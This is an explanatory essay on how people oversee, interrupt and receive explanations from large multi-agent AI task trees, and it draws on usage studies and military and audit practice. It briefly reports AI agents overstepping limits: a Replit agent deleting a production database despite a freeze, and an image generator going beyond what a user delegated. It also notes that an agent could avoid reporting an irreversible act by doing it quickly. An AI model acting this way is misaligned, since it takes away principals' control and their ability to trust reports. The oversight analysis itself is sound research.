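# Explanation and human re-entry in large AI task trees

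## Why a large AI task cannot be reviewed step by step

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools in a loop. It runs a command or a search, reads the result and picks its next action. When a job is too big for one agent, the system can divide it among dozens or hundreds. These agents take more actions than the person who set the job could sensibly read. That person still has authority over the job and has to live with the result, and would have made a few of the agents' choices differently. Explanation here means whatever lets the person understand those choices. Re-entry means the person returning to work that is still running, to stop it, catch up and redirect it.

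The principal is the person the agents work for. A task tree is a job split into subtasks, which agents may split again. The orchestrator is the agent at the top of the tree, which divides the job and reports to the principal. Each subagent below it does one subtask and reports to the agent that assigned it. A step is one action by one agent, such as a command, an edit or a message. A report is what an agent passes upward about its work, and the principal reads the last report in the chain.

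### How the job goes down the tree and what comes back

Anthropic's engineering account *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes this procedure in a product that answers questions by searching the web. The lead agent analyses the question, makes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the plan might otherwise drop out of its context window. The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, and here it holds only 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The lead agent then writes a brief for each subagent. The subagents search in parallel, each in its own context window, and send back their findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether to assign more work.

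The purpose of splitting a task among several models is to give each its own context. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 directing Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on its internal research test. It attributed the advantage of such systems mainly to the extra text they can process. They used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The tree is useful because the work does not fit in one model's context, and for the same reason the orchestrator does not see most of it.

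Claude Code, the same company's programming agent, applies this pattern to software. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, by default subagents can create further subagents down to three layers below the main conversation, and 20 can run at once, but there is no cap on the total over a session. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes a feature, released in late May of that year, in which the model writes a script that launches the agents. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, each run uses dozens to hundreds of agents, and a typical use is a 500-file migration.

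A subagent starts without its parent's conversation or tool results, unless it is created as a copy of the whole conversation. Apart from standing project instructions, it receives only the brief its parent writes, so Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* tells developers to include any file paths, error messages or earlier decisions in that brief. Briefs with too little detail lead to predictable mistakes. When early versions of the research system gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

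A subagent passes only its final message up to its parent, which may summarise that message again and lose more detail. The files the subagent opened and the commands it ran stay in its own transcript. When a principal asks the orchestrator why a subagent did something, the orchestrator can answer only from a report of the work, unless it goes back to the subagent or its transcript.

Claude Code stores the transcripts in separate files, for 30 days by default. During a scripted run, the user can also open any agent to see its brief, recent tool calls and result. The main obstacle to a principal reviewing everything is time rather than access, followed by the limits of what reading can reveal.

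### An invented example: the billing migration

Suppose a company moves its customer records to a new billing system, with figures invented for easy arithmetic. One orchestrator divides the job into 6 workstreams, each run by an agent that directs 8 subagents. Every agent takes 60 steps, and the principal needs 15 seconds to read a step.

| Layer | Agents | Steps | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
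| Orchestrator | 1 | 60 | 15 minutes |
| Workstream agents | 6 | 360 | 1.5 hours |
| Subagents | 48 | 2,880 | 12 hours |
| Whole tree | 55 | 3,300 | 13.75 hours |

The 3,300 steps include three choices by different subagents. One finds customers who appear twice and merges any two records that share an e-mail address. Another copies the invoices across and then deletes the old invoice table. A third decides how to name the exported files.

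These are decisions, meaning choices among real alternatives that shape later steps or the result. Most steps, such as opening a file, listing a directory or rerunning a test after a typing error, involve no choice that the principal could usefully dispute. In a log, decisions look like any other step. The deletion is one short command. The merge rule is one line of code, followed by hundreds of steps that carry balances and payment terms over to the merged records, each correct given the rule. But the rule is wrong if two customers share an address, as a married couple or two firms with the same bookkeeper might. If the subagent never raised that possibility, no step in the log shows anyone weighing it.

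Spending 13.75 hours reading the log probably would not give the principal control of the result. If it did, two days of reading would be reasonable for a job that might have taken a team several weeks. Fifteen seconds is enough to see what a command does, but seldom enough to see why it matters. The log can also grow faster than anyone can read it. If 20 agents each took a step every 30 seconds, they would add 40 steps a minute, while the principal would read only 4. The table would be gone before the principal reached the step that deleted it. Reading time also grows in proportion to the work, so a job ten times as large would need more than three working weeks of reading.

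Sampling the steps does not make the method reliable. Reading one step in twenty at random takes 41 minutes, and if each of the three choices sits in a single step, the chance of reading at least one of them is about 14%. To have a 90% chance of seeing the deletion, the principal would have to read 90% of the log.

Approving the plan at the start is not enough either. Claude Code can show the planned phases of a scripted run, and the script itself, before the run starts. But the script specifies which agents will receive which briefs, and it would not contain the merge rule. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes an ordinary program, which follows behaviour specified beforehand, from an agent, which works out its course of action as it runs. Many of the choices a principal might want to inspect therefore do not exist yet when the plan comes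 up for approval.

### How common such work is

Usage data show that people already delegate long jobs and run agents side by side, though most users do so modestly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work, up to June 2026. The researchers ran automated classifiers over users' messages and worked with the aggregated results, without reading the messages themselves. To gauge task length, they sampled a random 0.1% of personal accounts whose holders had allowed OpenAI to train on their data, and had a small model, gpt-5-mini, estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request without AI.

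By that estimate, the share of active users who sent at least one request amounting to more than eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share who sent at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2% over the same period. These figures measure what people asked for, not how much of it Codex finished or got right. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's own summary of the research, calls the thresholds directional rather than exact.

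Johnston and colleagues counted how many Codex threads each person had active at once, ignoring overlaps of 30 seconds or less. In the week before 11 June 2026, 28.6% of users inside OpenAI had five or more active at some point, and 10.7% never had more than one. Outside the company, 67.4% of users on business plans and 63.9% on personal plans never had more than one. A thread is a piece of work that the person started, so the count measures parallel delegation and is weak evidence of how many subagents an orchestrator had under it.

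Running times are just as uneven. The median OpenAI employee had Codex at work for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours in an average day, summed over agents that ran at the same time. Set against an eight-hour working day, that is nearly nine hours of agent activity for every hour the person is at work, and nobody reads at that rate. (The measure includes waits of up to half an hour between an agent's responses, so not all of it is activity that a person would need to read.)

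All of these data come from OpenAI measuring its own product, and its employees and paid contractors wrote the paper. The heaviest use comes from staff who face no usage limits and know the tool unusually well, which Johnston and colleagues acknowledge makes them unrepresentative. The data establish that some people now direct more agent work than they could follow, but are a poor guide to how many people will do so.

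### What a supervisor needs to know, and how supervisors lose it

Researchers on aviation and industrial control dealt with a similar difficulty long before language models. They say a supervisor needs situation awareness, that is, knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Endsley's 1995 paper *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* made it central to an account of how people make decisions while a system is changing. She identified attention and working memory as critical limits on acquiring it. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley reports that a review of major airline accidents between 1989 and 1992 found problems with situation awareness to be a major causal factor in 88% of those associated with human error.

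The model has three levels, and each depends on the one below. Perception is noticing the relevant facts. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* gives the example of a pilot reading altitude and heading. Comprehension puts those facts together into an account of what is going on, and projection extends that account into the near future. In the billing migration, the principal perceives that a subagent has merged records by e-mail address, comprehends that some of the merged records belong to different customers, and projects that those customers will get each other's invoices at the next billing run. A step log supplies only the first level. The principal has to build the other two, which is hard to do in working memory from 3,300 fragments.

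People also lose situation awareness when they hand work over. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty that operators of an automated system have in noticing that it has failed, understanding its state and taking over. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this problem using a navigation task partly or wholly automated by an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from specialists). When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The amount of control people had kept made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

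That finding counts against having the principal keep a progress panel open and glance at it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, classed supervising and monitoring an automated system as out-of-the-loop performance. On this view, a person can watch the whole run and still be badly placed to step in. To keep the operator involved, the same line of research looked at divisions of labour between full manual control and full automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined a range of them in a simulated control task.

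It is uncertain how far these results apply to large task trees. In the experiments, people worked with automation on a single task, and taking over meant doing that task by hand. A principal with 55 agents could not do all their work by hand and would not want to. Re-entry instead means changing a rule or a brief and letting the agents carry on. As in the experiments, though, a principal who has taken no part in the work will probably understand it less well when it goes wrong. If anything, the principal starts with less knowledge than the operators did, having seen neither the steps nor, in most cases, the briefs.

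The principal needs to understand the work well enough to correct it, without spending so much time that delegation is no longer worthwhile. Foster, in a paper that offers an argument and not an experiment, describes oversight as changing from issuing commands to allocating attention. Agents can help direct that attention by sending up reports or by escalating, which means passing a question or problem up the tree, and on to the principal if no agent on the way is allowed to settle it. The principal can also set checkpoints, which are planned points for checking the work before it continues, or interrupt without waiting for one.

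Each of these takes some of the principal's limited time. Suppose the principal of the billing migration is willing to give it one hour in total. In that hour, the principal could read 240 of the log's 3,300 steps, about 7%, and would probably miss all three choices. The principal could instead give each choice 20 minutes or, better, give the merge rule and the deletion half an hour each and skip the file names. That last option is possible only if something in the tree has picked out those two choices and brought them to the principal before the table is deleted.

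## When people want an explanation, an interruption or direct contact

The simplest way to pick out the merge rule and the deletion would be to rely on the principal to ask about anything odd, stop the agents when something looks wrong, and otherwise let them work. This succeeds only if the decisions that matter are also the ones that make people ask or step in. Some researchers have asked people what they want from a machine that works for them, and others have recorded what people do while one is working. What people say they want is weak evidence of what they will do, and neither their answers nor their recorded behaviour shows by itself whether the work came out better.

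### What people want explained

People want an explanation when a machine surprises them. Wang, Calandra and Klös surveyed 33 volunteers from academic institutions for *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025). The volunteers saw a picture of a kitchen with a household robot and read about chores in which the robot did something unexpected. In the paper's opening example, a person asks the robot to load the cups from the table into the dishwasher, but the robot goes to the dishwasher and opens it, leaving the cups on the table. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. If half the people at one level of surprise want an explanation, about 77% would want one at the next level up.

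The participants also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation.

| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that decided the action | 4.38 |
| Those circumstances plus a redundant action | 4.06 |
| The robot's current beliefs at length | 3.88 |
| The robot's current intentions at length | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

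A progress line such as "merging duplicate customers" belongs in the bottom row. For the dishwasher, the deciding circumstance would be that the robot cannot open the door with its hands full. Ratings fell when the explanation added information the person did not need.

The participants were only imagining a robot, and the researchers had chosen every action because it was likely to be unexpected. The survey also did not test whether the favoured explanations improved anyone's judgement. A bigger difficulty for task trees is that a person has to know about an action to be surprised by it. The participants read a description of what the robot did, but the principal of the billing migration sees almost none of the 3,300 steps.

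Wang and colleagues also built a procedure that decides when the robot should explain itself. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that the user would expect to follow. If its next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and then adds it to the list. A subagent could make the same comparison on the principal's behalf, and might flag the deletion of the invoice table. But it would then treat the next deletion as expected, even if that one removed a different table. It would probably not flag the merge rule, even if the rule was wrong, because merging records that share an e-mail address is ordinary.

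Some people ask for reasons unprompted. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 66 people solve Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a small grid to let a red car out. Of these, 22 worked alone and 44 had an AI helper that could take over for a few moves at a time. When asked open questions about the helper, five participants stressed the need for explanations. Eight complained that some of its moves looked meaningless or random, although the helper was a search algorithm that always played the shortest solution from the current position. One suspected it of choosing wrong moves on purpose. Another wanted a commentary so that the player could pick up where the helper had left off, which is close to what a principal needs on re-entry.

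Five out of 44 is a small minority, but because the question was open, the count includes only people who raised the point unprompted. These five were missing the reason for one move over another. People seldom ask simply why something happened; they ask why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. The usual source for this idea is the computer scientist Tim Miller's 2019 review of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and the social sciences. Wang and colleagues likewise describe human explanations as contrastive, meaning that they compare what happened with an alternative.

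In the migration, "Why did you merge these records?" might mean "Why didn't you leave both?" or "Why didn't you match on the tax number?" A good answer to one question could be useless for the other, so the agent has to work out which alternative the principal is thinking of. The principal must also have an alternative in mind. Someone who has never considered that two customers might share an e-mail address has no reason to ask about the merge rule.

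Records of real work show that people often ask coding agents for explanations. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, recorded between January and September 2026, from developers of public software projects who had opted into logging. A language model sorted the prompts by purpose and agreed with human labels on 76 of 100 test prompts. The largest specific group, 18.2%, were requests to understand existing code or behaviour, ahead of requests for new code at 12.1%. This group mixes questions about how a program works with questions about what the agent did, so it is a poor measure of how often people asked an agent to account for a choice.

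### When people interrupt

A human interruption is a stop or correction that a person starts while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how often people interrupt Claude Code, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

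More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic describes as "some form of active monitoring". If that is right, people can stop approving every action and still catch many problems, though they will catch them later.

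Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table ranks the most common reasons separately for each group.

| Why people interrupt Claude | Share | Why Claude stops itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
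| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Corrections and changed requirements make up 37% of the interruptions. In another 17%, the work was slow or excessive, and in 14%, people had what they needed or preferred to do the next part themselves. The table does not separate new users from experienced ones, so any of these reasons could account for the rise from 5% to 9%. The data cover one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the conversations to check how Claude had classified them.

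### Whether more interruptions mean closer watching

Several other things could produce the same rise. Most simply, experienced users' turns may last longer, which would give them more time to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption per minute stayed the same, turns about 1.8 times as long would raise the rate from 5% to 9%. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, reports that Claude does more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the subject. Expertise in a subject is not the same as experience with Claude Code, but the finding makes longer turns plausible. Another possible cause, which Anthropic mentions, is that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

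Interruptions may also be replacing refusals. A new user who dislikes what Claude is about to do can decline to approve it, but a user with auto-approval on has to interrupt. If refusals do not count as interruptions, the measured interruption rate will rise as people turn on auto-approval, even if they correct Claude as often as before.

The people at the experienced end of the curve are also unusually heavy users. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Lighter users contribute only to the earlier part of the curve, and the heavy users who remain at the end may have been quick to interrupt from their first week.

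Inside Anthropic, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This counts interventions per session, not per turn, so it does not contradict the other figures, but it shows that people can intervene less as they and the models improve. On Anthropic's public API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude estimated both percentages, and Anthropic regards them as upper limits.

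Active monitoring probably explains some of the rise. Someone who stops an agent partway through a turn to supply a missing fact must have been watching at that moment. But the rate doesn't measure how many problems people missed, because the 91% of turns that ran without interruption include both turns where nothing went wrong and turns where nobody was looking. Researchers could plant errors in an agent's work and count how many new and experienced users caught. Until someone does that, the rise is weak evidence that experienced users oversee agents well.

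Baumann and colleagues provide an independent check on how often people interrupt, but not on how that changes with experience. In their Claude Code sessions, people interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed fairly stable from January to September. These rates are close to Anthropic's figure for new users, although people who volunteer to log their sessions with a new tool are presumably not beginners. The logs leave out sessions whose output the developer abandoned, so some interruptions are probably missing.

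The two datasets differ on whether Claude or people stop the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that both became more common on complex tasks. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, Claude asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Baumann and colleagues give as their example of a clarification a call to the tool that presents a question with options. If they counted only those calls, they would have missed questions that Claude typed at the end of an ordinary reply.

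Many interruptions came when Claude Code had finished planning and was about to act. The tool call that ends planning makes up 0.1% of all tool calls in the data, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Users also see the finished plan at this point, so some of these interruptions may be users rejecting the plan.

Far more often, people objected after the agent had finished. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. People lose little by waiting when the median turn lasts about 20 seconds, as in these sessions, or 45 seconds, as in Anthropic's. In a migration that runs for hours, the agents could do a lot of work based on the merge rule before the principal had a finished result to object to. Watching a task tree for an afternoon is also much harder than watching a screen for 45 seconds.

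Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, looked more closely at why people step in by recording 20 people as each did 20 web tasks with a single browser agent. People stepped in when the agent made an error, could not manage a menu or captcha, or went against a preference, sometimes one they had never stated. Someone who asks an agent to buy toothpaste may not think to name a brand until the agent picks the wrong one. Watching the agent helped these people discover what they wanted, a chance that a principal who sees only a final report does not get.

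The participants also differed in how they stepped in. Some almost never did, some waited until late in a task and then finished it themselves, some traded control back and forth with the agent, and some made brief early corrections and then returned control. The researchers told their clustering method to find four groups, which is a lot for 20 people. Still, a fixed rule about when to involve the person would probably suit some participants much better than others.

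### Direct contact

Direct contact means a live exchange instead of a report. It may be with a particular subagent, an agent that calls on the person, or a human responsible for something the work affects.

The studies are most informative about agents that initiate contact with the person. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) built a system that offers help before anyone asks for it. Thirty-two people answered general-knowledge questions while the system estimated their mental strain from their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system offered an explanation from a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, and the person could decline.

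The system adjusted its threshold for offering help after every question. In the main condition, if a person answered incorrectly without having been offered help, the system lowered the threshold so that it would step in sooner next time. If the person declined help and answered correctly, it raised the threshold. In the two comparison conditions, it adjusted the threshold in the opposite direction or at random. In the main condition, the share of correct answers rose from 41% to 62%, and people accepted help more often than in either comparison condition.

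This is good evidence that timing matters, but it does not show that unrequested help is better than silence or help on request, because the study tested neither. The backwards rule also raised the threshold after an unaided mistake, so people who needed help may have received fewer offers as well as badly timed ones. The system also had to know which answers were correct to adjust the threshold, and no agent in the billing migration has that information.

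Another difference is that Liu's system interrupted people to help them, whereas a subagent usually contacts the principal to get help, such as a fact or a ruling. The principal may find that less welcome. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier survey research that probably does apply to task trees. In that research, often fewer than 10% of respondents used optional clarifications, and people had often misread the question before any help reached them. People who have misunderstood something may not know that they need to ask.

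People disagree about who should initiate help. In the puzzle study, some participants got help by pressing a button. Others set a time limit beforehand, and the helper stepped in after they had been idle that long. Some of those with the button wanted the helper to detect when they were stuck, while one person with the timer wanted a button. Luo and colleagues also questioned the 22 people who had worked alone. Of the 12 who planned their moves, 10 preferred to ask for help themselves. Of the 9 who worked by trial and error, 5 preferred help that came after failed attempts.

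None of these studies measured contact with a particular subagent. Participants in the web and puzzle studies dealt with only one agent. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code delegated at least one task to a subagent 48% of the time, so there were subagents to contact, but the published rates are for turns in the session as a whole.

None of these studies measured how often people want to speak to a responsible human. In the migration, that might be the accountant who knows which firms share a bookkeeper, or the administrator with the authority to delete the old table. People have an obvious reason to speak to them, because no agent in the tree has their knowledge or authority, but this is an inference from an example, without usage data. The studies also didn't observe anyone supervising a task tree with dozens of agents, so applying their results on explanation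 and interruption to that setting is also an extrapolation.

### What people prefer and what improves their results

The puzzle study measured both preference and performance, and the two did not match. Players started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents for every move the helper made. Their bonus was the average amount they had left per puzzle. On a seven-point scale, players with the timer rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 and the quality and sufficiency of its help at 4.8. Players with the button rated them at 4.1 and 3.8. These differences were statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. Three other scales showed no significant difference.

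People made about the same overall progress on the puzzles with the timer, with the button and with no helper. Those who worked alone kept more of their money than those with the timer, though the difference was barely statistically significant. People somewhat preferred an arrangement that did not measurably help them, but Luo and colleagues had sized the groups to detect large effects and could have missed a modest benefit.

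Acceptance rates can also mislead. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code with sessions in which the developer and the agent shared the writing. Developers kept more of the agent's lines in the fully delegated sessions (65.0%, against 55.9% in the shared ones), but an automated code scanner also found more new security problems there (0.47 per 1,000 added lines, against 0.15). People interrupted and objected at similar rates in both, so the number of interventions gave little sign of the difference in security.

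That comparison is a reason not to treat acceptance or frequent intervention as a measure of good oversight, but it does not prove that delegation caused the problems. Developers may delegate different kinds of project, and a single rule about one type of configuration file accounts for a third of the scanner's findings.

People can also prefer the help that gives them better results. Liu's participants answered more questions correctly with well-timed help, and they rated the system that gave it as more efficient, dependable and benevolent. Guo and colleagues trained a model to predict when users would step in, and people rated web agents that used it 36.8% more useful. That rating, like any stated preference for checks partway through a job, would need to be tested against the quality of the finished work.

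Ratings are especially unreliable in a task tree because the principal can judge only the reports that arrive. Suppose the orchestrator of the billing migration sends short, clear reports that explain every decision they mention but omit the merge rule. The principal would have good reason to rate those reports highly until the rule caused customers to receive each other's invoices.

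## Which decisions the person needs to understand

Clear reports are of little use if they cover the wrong decisions, so the agents need a standard for choosing which decisions to bring to the principal. Six tests help, and each identifies some decisions that the others would miss.

### Tests of importance

A decision matters more if nobody can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners about the permissions they give to agents. They cared whether they could undo an action, whether it matched what they had wanted, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A decision can become harder to undo over time. The billing company could separate two wrongly merged records on the day of the merge, but after the next billing run it could not take back an invoice that the wrong customer had opened.

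An agent may be able to do something that its principal never authorized. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, calls it a "boundary violation" when an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In one of its examples, a student wanted a more professional headshot, and the image generator lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (2026), 95% of participants said that a human must always confirm a critical business decision before an agent takes it. Few people would want an agent to take a critical decision alone, so that figure means little by itself. The participants' examples are more useful, and include spending above a set limit, choosing a supplier and anything that affects employees.

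Some choices have no correct answer apart from what the principal wants. The merge rule is partly such a choice. Whether two records belong to one customer is a fact, and a subagent could check the tax numbers. But no rule will be right every time, so the company has to decide whether it would rather send one customer two invoices or send an invoice to the wrong customer. The subagent cannot look up this preference unless someone has written it down.

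How much later work depends on a decision also matters. A wrong merge rule spoils the hundreds of steps that build on it. Usually nothing depends on the names of the exported files. But if the accounting department runs a nightly program that finds those files by name, a new naming scheme could break it, and the subagent may have no information about that program.

Departures from instructions deserve the principal's attention even when they are sensible, because the principal will otherwise keep planning as if the agents had followed the instructions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes how an agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database despite an explicit freeze. An agent can have general permission to delete tables and still be told to leave a particular one alone. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends that permission systems separate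 what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

The agent's own doubt is probably the least reliable test. If a subagent hesitated between e-mail addresses and tax numbers, the principal might well have chosen differently. But a lack of doubt proves little, since a subagent that never considered that people can share an e-mail address would be confident in its rule.

### A formula for ranking decisions

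The tests can point in different directions. File names depend on the principal's taste, for example, but a bad choice costs almost nothing. Such cases are easier to compare in a common unit. The formula below is an illustration, not an established or tested method:

value of showing a decision = q × L × r − c

Here q is the chance that the principal would choose differently, L is the loss, in hours of work, if the choice stands, r is the share of that loss that the principal can still avoid, and c is the time it takes to read about the decision, which is 0.1 hours (six minutes). The other figures are guesses for the billing migration.

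| Decision | q | L | r | Value in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the invoice table, before it happens | 0.05 | 200 | 1 | 9.9 |
| Merging records by e-mail address | 0.2 | 40 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Naming the exported files | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.04 |
| Deleting the invoice table, after it happens | 0.05 | 200 | 0 | −0.1 |

There is a one-in-five chance that the principal would want a different merge rule. In that case the damage would take 40 hours to repair, and 90% of it is still avoidable. Showing the decision therefore saves an average of 0.2 × 40 × 0.9 = 7.2 hours, or 7.1 after subtracting reading time. The file names matter least of the three choices, but the principal is most likely to dispute them, so agents that reported whatever was most open to dispute would start with the file names.

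The estimates can be rough. A decision is worth showing when q is greater than c / (L × r). That threshold is one in 2,000 for the deletion, about one in 360 for the merge rule, and one in two for the file names. An agent could underestimate the chance of an objection to the deletion by a factor of 50 and still correctly report it. But it would fail to report the deletion if it put that chance at zero, as it might if it had never thought of an alternative.

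Most of the tests affect one of the formula's terms. Doubt, departures from instructions and dependence on the principal's preferences raise q. Dependent work raises L and, as it accumulates, lowers r. An irreversible act reduces r to zero immediately. The formula has no term for authority, because a decision that belongs to the principal should go to the principal regardless of its score.

A positive score may not be enough when time is short. If the principal has an hour and each decision takes six minutes to read, they can read only ten. The principal may also want half an hour to think about each of the two serious decisions. Raising c to 0.5 lowers the deletion's score to 9.5 and the merge rule's to 6.7, so their order doesn't change. Hours of repair are a poor measure of some losses, such as a customer's private invoice reaching a stranger, so L has to include more than the company's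 own time.

### Why irreversible acts still need reporting

Once the subagent has deleted the table, the value of showing the decision falls from 9.9 to −0.1. If the score alone determined what went into reports, an agent could avoid reporting a deletion by carrying it out quickly. The principal still needs to know about the deletion, because they have to answer for the result, perhaps to an accountant looking for an old invoice, and may need to stop other agents from doing the same thing. The formula leaves out both reasons because it counts only the loss from this one choice.

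Military headquarters report serious incidents separately from the information a commander needs for decisions. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a guide to practice in US joint commands, describes serious incident reports, which may require no decision from the commander but may lead to a report to higher headquarters or a press release. Bolton and Prescott (2024), in *Commander's Critical Information Requirements*, report that staffs often confuse these notifications with the information needed for a decision. A task tree could likewise keep one list that ranks open decisions and another that records every irreversible act of any consequence.

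### How managers, commanders and auditors choose

Management by exception, in which a supervisor hears only about what departs from the normal, is more than a century old. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), quote Frederick Taylor's 1911 advice that managers should receive only condensed reports, after an assistant has pointed out the especially good and especially bad departures from past averages. In a task tree, the orchestrator would take the assistant's role. This method can miss a bad decision that looks normal. The merge rule causes no error messages, and the deletion may be a routine part of the plan.

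Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, a disturbance in the process, from an exception, a judgement that whoever is dealing with a situation is not coping or may soon stop coping. A failed file transfer is an anomaly, and the principal doesn't need to know about it if the subagent fixes it. If the subagent has retried 40 times without finding the cause, that is an exception.

Dekker and Woods studied how hard it is to judge when to step in, working with four air traffic controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot. The group worked through an incident in a proposed system where pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. One aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting just after starting to climb, with heavy traffic on the way. The controllers considered taking control of all the incoming aircraft, then only the nearest ones, then just issuing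 a warning, but could not agree on any option. They concluded that controllers who step in early have too little evidence to justify it, and those who wait have too little time left to help.

They argue that an automatic alarm does not remove the problem, because its threshold is typically reached too early or too late. They recommend that the machine keep the supervisor informed of how much difficulty it is having. The sessions had no hard time limit and used static radar pictures, so they illustrate the dilemma but don't show how often it would arise.

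Commanders' critical information requirements start from the person who will decide. The commander approves a list of the information needed for coming decisions, and subordinates look for it. The U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* quotes an Army field manual under which each requirement applies only to the commander who specifies it and to a specific operation. Bolton and Prescott recommend working backwards from the decisions the commander expects to face. For each decision, the staff write an "if" about the adversary or the surroundings, an "and" about their own forces, and a "then" that states the decision. In the migration, one entry might be "If a rule merges records with different tax numbers, and the agents have not yet moved the balances, then the principal decides whether to change the rule."

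This method depends on anticipating decisions, and Joint Staff J7 acknowledges that it is hard to predict every decision a senior commander may face in a complex setting. It advises headquarters to review the list periodically. It also warns that commanders slow their subordinates down when they demand information about decisions they have already delegated. A principal who asked to see every file name would cause the same kind of delay. Both military sources base their advice on observations of exercises and headquarters, and neither compares teams with and without such a list.

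Auditors use materiality to decide which errors in a company's accounts matter. In a bulletin in the Federal Register (1999), the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) call a matter material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would consider it important. They accept a percentage rule of thumb as a first step, but not as a substitute for considering all the circumstances. A formula for ranking decisions should likewise be only a first step. Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* quotes John White, a former SEC official, on the importance of the word "would". If the test were what "could" matter to someone, companies would have reason to send shareholders an avalanche of trivial information.

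According to the Journal of Accountancy (1999), the bulletin requires companies and auditors to judge items both individually and collectively. Suppose all 48 subagents in the migration round balances the same way, there is a 15% chance that the principal would object, and each subagent's work would take half an hour to correct. One subagent's choice scores 0.15 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = −0.025, so none of them would report it. Together, the 48 choices would take 24 hours to correct and score 0.15 × 24 × 1 − 0.1 = 3.5. Each subagent sees only its own part, so an agent higher in the tree has to add them up.

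The bulletin also warns that an intentional misstatement may be illegal even if the amount is immaterial. Similarly, a deliberate departure from the principal's instructions may be worth reporting however small it is, because it affects how far the principal can trust the agent. However, a "reasonable person" is a poor guide to one principal's preferences, and the commander's practice of stating requirements in person suits those better.

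### Decisions that people keep for themselves

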